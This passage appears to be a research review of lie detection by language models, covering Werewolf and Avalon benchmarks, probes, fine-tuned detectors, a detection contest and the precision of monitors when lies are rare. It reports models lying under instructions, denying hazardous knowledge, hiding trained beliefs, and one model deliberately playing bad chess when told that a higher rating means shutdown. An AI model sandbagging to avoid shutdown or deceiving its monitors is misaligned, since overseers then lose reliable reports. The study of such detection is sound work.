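These results are much better than GPT-4-Turbo's in Mafia, but the games are too different for a direct comparison. More conversation didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol named both evil players in 9 of the 10 games that ended after three rounds, but in 4 of the 10 that lasted five. The longer games may have been harder, and each detector read its own earlier conclusions, so an early mistake could persist.

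Saad and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the evidence came from the dialogue. In 238 games, the quest results alone left at least two possible pairs of evil players, and a random choice among those pairs would be right 28.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 wrote reference solutions after reading both the quest results and the dialogue, and these were right 92.9% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the dialogue.

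The dialogue probably contributed less than that suggests. The reference solutions also used the votes and team choices, which the researchers' program had generated partly according to the players' roles. In 79% of cases, two candidate solutions met all the quality criteria, and a judge that knew the roles chose the one closer to the truth.

Models wrote each line of the artificial dialogue from instructions that specified the player's role, a tactic such as "hard lying" and a level of skill. The researchers wanted the least skilled deceivers to give themselves away, for example by contradicting themselves, so the conversations contained signs of deception by design. In 20 games between people, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B named both evil players 35% of the time, compared with 72% in the artificial games. Without training, the model did so 20% or 40% of the time, depending on the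 prompt.

Kang and colleagues provide a more useful comparison, because they used Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without a record of players' roles and night actions. As a detector, the model received only images, audio, the conversation so far and the rules. It correctly labeled 68.6% of utterances in the novices' games as true, false or neutral. When it prepared the study's labels, it also had the record, and people who checked a fifth of the novices' utterances agreed with 96.6% of its labels. The labeling instructions also included a detailed rulebook, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But it suggests that Gemini's main problem as a detector was missing information, and that it could compare a claim with the record once it had one.

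Gemini scored 68.6% on all utterances, but it labeled only 26.0% correctly among those that matter most, the ones that were actually true or false. GPT-4o scored 74.0% on all utterances and 27.6% on these. Scores this far below one half suggest that the models often labeled factual claims neutral, which would leave those claims unchecked.

### How much the wording matters

Poor detection in these games is weak evidence for the surface explanation. In a game like the one Kao and colleagues used, even a detector that compared every claim with every other would have few contradictions to find, so the pessimistic explanation also predicts low scores. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to reword a statement without changing the claim or the game. None of these studies did that, though a few of their results are relevant.

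Costa and Vicente randomized the speaking order. Mafiosos won 41.5% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 35.4% overall, and the detective's side gained about seven percentage points when the detective spoke last. This advantage could come from better arguments, because the last speaker can answer everyone else. A player's name doesn't help them argue, so it is a better test of whether the models respond to irrelevant details. Players called Bob won 56.0% of their games and players called Diana 53.8%, so the models did respond to names, but the effect was small.

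Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how much single messages changed a listener's suspicions. They collected 1,224 accusations from 200 Werewolf games between models and tested 40 configurations of freely downloadable models as listeners on the villagers' side. Each listener rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf) before the message, then rated how far the message had changed its view. Suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.49 points when a villager made a tentative accusation and 0.98 points when a villager made a direct one. When the accuser was a wolf, the average increases were 0.30 and 0.74.

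Bolder wording was therefore associated with a larger change of mind whether or not the accuser was honest, as the surface explanation predicts. But players may also accuse more directly when they have better evidence, and the study didn't compare the same accusation worded both ways.

Other results from Yang and colleagues count against the simplest surface explanation, that models respond only to how a message reads. Models with at least 30 billion parameters reacted very differently to accusers they already distrusted. When a distrusted wolf accused someone, their suspicion of the target fell slightly, by 0.12 points, and their suspicion of the wolf rose by 0.47. These models were using the speaker's history, but they could be wrong about it. They were nearly as resistant to villagers they had mistakenly come to distrust, and when they trusted the accuser, they believed wolves about as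 readily as villagers.

The judges in the Chinese Werewolf study by Cui and colleagues received one utterance at a time, without the conversation history. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, recognized 85% to 100% of the good side's utterances but only 35% to 70% of the wolves', depending on which model was playing. The wolf utterances it missed contained more aggressive vocabulary than those it caught. In the games as a whole, ordinary villagers used more of this vocabulary than ordinary wolves did, so the judge may have missed some wolves because they sounded like villagers. That would be a kind of surface reading, but the judge had little other information to use.

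Kang and colleagues labeled individual lies, which would allow a more decisive test. Researchers could write a smoother and a clumsier version of a player's false claim about their role, then give both to a detector with and without the record of the night's actions. If the detector missed more of the smoother versions even when it had the record, that would be strong evidence for the surface explanation.

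## How far a model can be trusted to monitor conversations

Many of the weakest results in lie detection come from small or old models, but tests from 2026 suggest that better models may only partly reduce the problem. Strong models detect lies well when they can see evidence of what the speaker believes. Without that evidence, even a very strong model can do little better than guess. Lies are also rare in most real conversations, which makes a detector far less useful than its test scores suggest.

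Most of these tests use language models as the speakers. Researchers can ask a model the same question many times, with and without giving it a reason to lie, and compare the answers, which they can't do with a contractor.

### Asking a model about its own lies

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models. They first asked a model a question neutrally and took the answer as its belief. Then they asked again under pressure, for example with a threat or a role to play, and counted a contradictory answer as a possible lie. In one of their 12 settings, they told the model in its instructions that its chess rating was close to a limit and that exceeding it would mean permanent shutdown. The model then missed a checkmate in two moves and kept its wrong move when asked to reconsider.

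GPT-5 reviewed the possible lies with access to the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels. Some of the original labels counted any switch to the user's opinion as a lie, even though models sometimes change their answers at random. The reviewed labels are uncertain too. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator more often than four other candidate judges did, but the annotator checked at most ten transcripts of each kind, and GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on only six of the ten about games.

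The researchers then asked the models whether they had lied. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the prompt and the kind of lie, and smaller models did little better than chance.

Qwen3-235B's score is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would monitor other people. The model was judging its own lies, so it had much of the same information as the speaker. In some settings the speaker's instructions openly told it to lie, and three of the four prompts showed the detector those instructions, so it could catch such lies just by reading the instructions.

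If 10% of the labels in an evenly balanced set were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score only 0.90. A score of 0.98 therefore means that either nearly all the labels were right or Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 tended to make the same mistakes.

Models did better when the prompt asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when it asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and that asking in the third person gets around this. But the simplest third-person prompt also let the model write out its reasons before giving a score from 1 to 100, while the simplest direct question required a single letter. Some of the improvement may therefore come from being able to reason before answering.

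### Why training did not carry over to new lies

Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to detect lies, using about 5,000 examples for each group of lie types. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds, barely above what the same model achieved with a prompt alone. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't improve detection of new kinds.

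How well a detector worked on a new kind of lie depended on how similar that lie looked to the ones it was trained on. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to handle ASCII text also did well on models that deliberately played bad chess, since in both cases the model pretends to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

One would expect this if training rewards any feature that separates the examples. When every lie in the training data is a false claim of inability, a detector can score almost perfectly by flagging claims of inability, without comparing them with what the speaker believes. That feature is useless when the lies consist of flattery instead. The trained detectors thus had a version of the weakness that the surface explanation describes, although they had learned it from their training examples.

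Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, so it can't learn to report it. Or a model playing a press officer may hold different beliefs while in the role, in which case some of the statements counted as lies were not lies. They did not test which of these explanations was responsible.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies by four models. In one of its seven settings, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to detect these lies from the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model play characters who conceal what they know and characters who are open about it, and used the difference in activity as a lie detector. It flagged 88% of the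 lies, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and practically none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denials, whether or not they were lies.

The researchers then kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The three main detectors built from role-play scored an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.72, no better than the best scores from directions chosen at random. A detector built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody can answer reached 0.79. That score doesn't prove the detector measured what the model knew, because the lies and the honest replies answered different questions.

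A detector can do worse than chance outside its training data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a simple probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B and tested it in four of the settings. When the model was trying to convince a user of something false about itself, the probe scored 0.76 or 0.84, depending on which layer of the model they used. On denials of hazardous knowledge it scored 0.13 or 0.14, meaning it nearly always rated the honest reply as more suspicious than the lie. A probe trained on examples from that same setting reached about 0.95, so the model's activity did contain a sign of the lie, but not the one the first probe had learned.

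### More capable speakers

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested four methods of detecting lies on 31 freely downloadable models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under instructions that led them to be honest or to lie. All four methods worked better when the model answering was more capable, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. One method used GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge for every model, so the study doesn't show how much better a stronger judge would be.

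The judge read the speaker's reply and any reasoning written before it, but not the instructions to lie. Its balanced accuracy was 0.98 when the speaker was Kimi K2.6 or GLM 5.1, but 0.52 to 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and two Gemma 3 models, which answer without writing out their reasoning first.

This comparison is useful evidence on whether strong models remove the problem. GPT-5.5 Pro could surely have answered many of the trivia questions itself, so it could often tell that a reply was false. But under its instructions a sincere mistake was not a lie, and without the reasoning it had little evidence to distinguish the two. Its ratings may also have been cautious, since only a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 counted as calling a reply a lie. The published scores for these four models can't separate the two causes.

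The researchers also tested models they had trained to act on a hidden belief, such as that the user is female, while denying it. The table compares balanced accuracy on these models with balanced accuracy on lies prompted by instructions. The judge's figures for prompted lies come from the two Qwen models that the researchers later trained.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
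| GPT-5.5 Pro, reading the reply and the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |
| Probe of the speaker's activity during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe of its activity when it answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Its yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The comparison favors the judge, since the researchers used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. The probe of activity during the reply did less badly than its 0.52 suggests. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above truths fairly often, but its threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary requests, was wrong for this material. The AUROC of the method using unrelated questions fell further, from 0.93 to 0.62.

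Cooney and colleagues also gave an untrained model the same secret about the user's gender through its instructions. The probe of the reply and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, but the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so training seems to explain the drop only for that probe. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

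Developers have released stronger models than GPT-5.5 Pro since then. They should do better at finding contradictions and checking facts, but they still can't use reasoning that the speaker never wrote down.

### One lie in a hundred messages

Hopkins and colleagues tested their trained detectors on sets with equal numbers of lies and truths, and balanced accuracy gives the two equal weight. Real conversations contain far fewer lies. If $p$ is again the share of lies, and $H$ and $F$ the shares of lies and truths that the detector flags, then

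$$\text{precision}=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. A balanced accuracy of 0.82 could mean that it catches 82% of the lies and wrongly flags 18% of the honest statements. It would then flag 82 lies and 1,782 honest statements, so 4.4% of its flags would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how the errors divide between missed lies and false alarms. A detector that catches 65% of lies and flags 1% of truths also has a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it would catch 65 of the 100 lies and raise 99 false alarms, for a precision of 40%. A low false-alarm rate therefore matters more for a monitor than a high balanced accuracy. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 82 of the 100 lies, a detector could flag at most 0.83% of honest statements.

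The next table shows the results different AUROCs would give if the operator set the threshold to flag exactly 1% of honest statements. It relies on the same bell-curve assumption as d′.

| AUROC | Lies caught out of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8 | 99 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 0.98 | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 83 | 99 | 46% |

Hopkins and colleagues' trained detectors achieved AUROCs of at most 0.95 on familiar lies and 0.75 on unfamiliar ones. An operator who tested a detector only on familiar lies would expect it to catch half of all lies, but it might catch only one in twelve unfamiliar ones.

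Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in each setting, and none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on average. A threshold set on other material can catch even fewer lies. One of their probes ranked the denials of hazardous knowledge well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but it flagged none of the 139 lies when its threshold was based on ordinary requests. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using honest messages from the conversations that the monitor will read.

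Detectors of human lies also perform poorly when lies are rare. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when one class makes up 90% of the statements, the classifiers in their review average 83.6% accuracy, which is lower than the 90% they would score by always guessing the larger class.

A monitor with a precision of 4.4% would still be useful for choosing which statements to check. Someone who checked only the 1,864 flagged statements would find 82 of the 100 lies while reading less than a fifth of the material. About one in 450 of the statements the monitor didn't flag would be a lie. But the monitor wouldn't be useful for anything else, because nearly everyone it flagged would be honest.

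### True statements that mislead

These calculations count only lies. A contractor who never inspected the pumps could instead write, "I was at the plant first thing on Monday," which may be true but still lead the manager to believe the inspection took place.

Berger measured how much detectors miss in this way. He trained truth probes on three small models, then tested the probes on 97 questions. Each question had an honest answer, a lie, and a reply that was misleading but not false. For example, one question asks what industry Broadcom operates in. The honest answer is semiconductors, and the misleading reply is that Broadcom originally made LEDs.

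| Model | What the probe read | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reply only | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| | Question and reply | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reply only | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| | Question and reply | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Reply only | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| | Question and reply | 65% | 82% | 19% |

When given only the reply, all three probes flagged lies far more often than misleading truths. This is unsurprising, because a true sentence about LEDs is misleading only as an answer to a particular question. When the question was included in both training and testing, the probes flagged 17 to 26 percentage points more of the misleading truths and raised fewer false alarms. Mistral-7B's results are hard to interpret because its probes were right only 61% to 66% of the time on ordinary true and false statements.

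The probes may have detected irrelevant answers, which is simpler than detecting deception. Many of Berger's misleading replies don't answer the question. One reply to a question about what hippos eat is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. A detector of irrelevant answers would flag that reply even if it couldn't detect deceit. Such a detector could still be useful, because Mr Bronston's answer about his company's bank account also avoided the question. But honest people avoid questions too, and in *WOLF* the players suspected honest players with secrets at least as much as werewolves.

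A line in a detector's instructions can determine whether it looks for statements that are true but misleading. Cooney and colleagues told GPT-5.5 Pro that evasion and vagueness are not lies unless the speaker asserts something they believe to be false. The definitions in Hopkins and colleagues' prompts included omissions, half-truths and statements that are technically true but misleading. A detector would flag Bronston's testimony only under the second set of instructions. A company buying a monitor should find out which definition the monitor uses.

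### Detectors that can ask questions

A monitor that only reads a conversation is limited to what the speaker wrote, but some detectors can also question the speaker. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest, ranked entries by their average AUROC on hidden test sets. The speakers were language models that had lied because of their instructions or training. According to EleutherAI, a research group that entered the contest, detectors could question the speaker freely and use a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In a separate track, they could also read the speaker's internal activity.

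The table gives average AUROCs on the two sets that teams used to compare their methods before the final test.

| Method | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the conversation | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Speaker answers unrelated questions | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Speaker evaluates its own reply | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| EleutherAI, without internal activity | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with internal activity | 0.99 | 0.90 |

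The simple ways of questioning the speaker were close to useless. In EleutherAI's first method, the judge answered the user's question before seeing the speaker's reply, and never questioned the speaker. It then rewrote the reply as a numbered list of claims, without the emphasis and hedging, and decided whether any claim was false or misleading. It made this decision twice, swapping the order of the options "honest" and "deceptive". The method raised AUROC on Notus from 0.56 to 0.88, using the same small judge model that the rules allowed everyone.

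The result is good evidence for the set-up explanation, but the method is closer to fact-checking than to lie detection. Under its instructions, a single false detail makes a reply deceptive, so it would flag an honest mistake. It also relies on the judge's knowledge instead of a record, which works for claims about the chemical properties of chlorine but not for claims about the contractor's pumps.

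The judge's knowledge can also help it estimate what the speaker knows, and so detect a lie even when an honest reply would use the same words. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for the first 60 and honest for the others. Three judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking only whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question gave about 0.82, because models trained on similar text tend to know similar things.

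Questioning worked better when it cast the speaker as an outside auditor. EleutherAI's second method showed the speaker its own conversation as someone else's and asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest. Combined with one probe, the method raised the overall average from 0.926 to 0.945, although the score for one of the three speakers on Notus fell. Al Zami and colleagues report that the best entries on the hidden sets also used active methods, such as having the speaker judge its own transcript. This fits Hopkins and colleagues' finding that models judge better in the third person.

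The hidden sets were much harder than the practice ones. Al Zami and colleagues ran their own detectors on eight of the ten hidden sets, and one version scored 0.799, which would have placed third among the 30 published entries. So at most two entries averaged above 0.80 on those eight sets, whereas the two leading teams had both passed 0.94 on the practice sets.

The usefulness of direct questions also depends on how accurately the speaker can report on itself. Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training, and it falsely confessed on four, including one about having a hidden objective. Newer methods rely less on the answer. *Telling FIBS*, which includes tests on Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3, adds a follow-up question after each step of a model's work, fills in "Yes" on one copy and "No" on another, and compares the model's internal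 activity on the two. This method can't be used on a human contractor, but a monitor could ask which pump the contractor inspected first and compare the answer with the log.

### What a monitor needs

A model that monitors conversations most needs a record to check statements against. GPT-5.5 Pro did well when it could read the speaker's reasoning and poorly when it had only the reply. For a human speaker, the equivalent evidence is earlier messages, logs, receipts and access records. The best record is one the speaker cannot edit or copy from.

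The monitor should then check claims one at a time, as VISTA does, and name the item that each claim conflicts with. A manager can verify an alert such as "Turn 7 gives 3.1 bar for pump 4, but the log entry is 2.1 bar" in a few seconds. A suspicion score of 8 out of 10 for the whole chat could take an hour to investigate. With more than 20 false alarms for every lie, people may stop reading alerts that take that long to check. Checking claims separately also lets the monitor report a mismatch without accusing anyone of lying.

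A monitor also needs a way to answer "cannot tell". The scale that Cooney and colleagues gave their judge included "unsure", but they counted every score below 8 as honest. Hopkins and colleagues likewise preferred the label "not a lie" for claims that nothing supported or contradicted. That is reasonable for scoring a test, but a monitor that did the same would hide the difference between the reading, which matches the log, and the noise from pump 2, which nobody recorded.

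"Cannot tell" is most useful when it leads someone to check. Suppose a missed lie costs $C_M$, a false accusation costs $C_F$, and a check that settles the matter costs $C_A$. If the probability of a lie is $q$, letting the statement pass costs $qC_M$ on average and making an accusation costs $(1-q)C_F$. Checking is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{C_A}{C_M}<q<1-\frac{C_A}{C_F}$$

If missing a lie is 50 times as bad as having to check a statement, and a false accusation is 20 times as bad, the manager should check any statement with a 2% to 95% probability of being a lie. The flagged statements in the earlier example are worth checking because their probability is 4.4%, but the others, at about 0.2%, are not.

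The total loss, measured in units of one check, depends heavily on this choice. Ignoring all 10,000 statements would give a loss of 5,000, because of the 100 missed lies. Checking every statement would give a loss of 10,000. Checking only the flagged ones would reduce it to 2,764, including the loss from the 18 lies that the monitor missed. Treating every flag as proof of a lie would raise it to 36,540, over seven times the loss from having no monitor.
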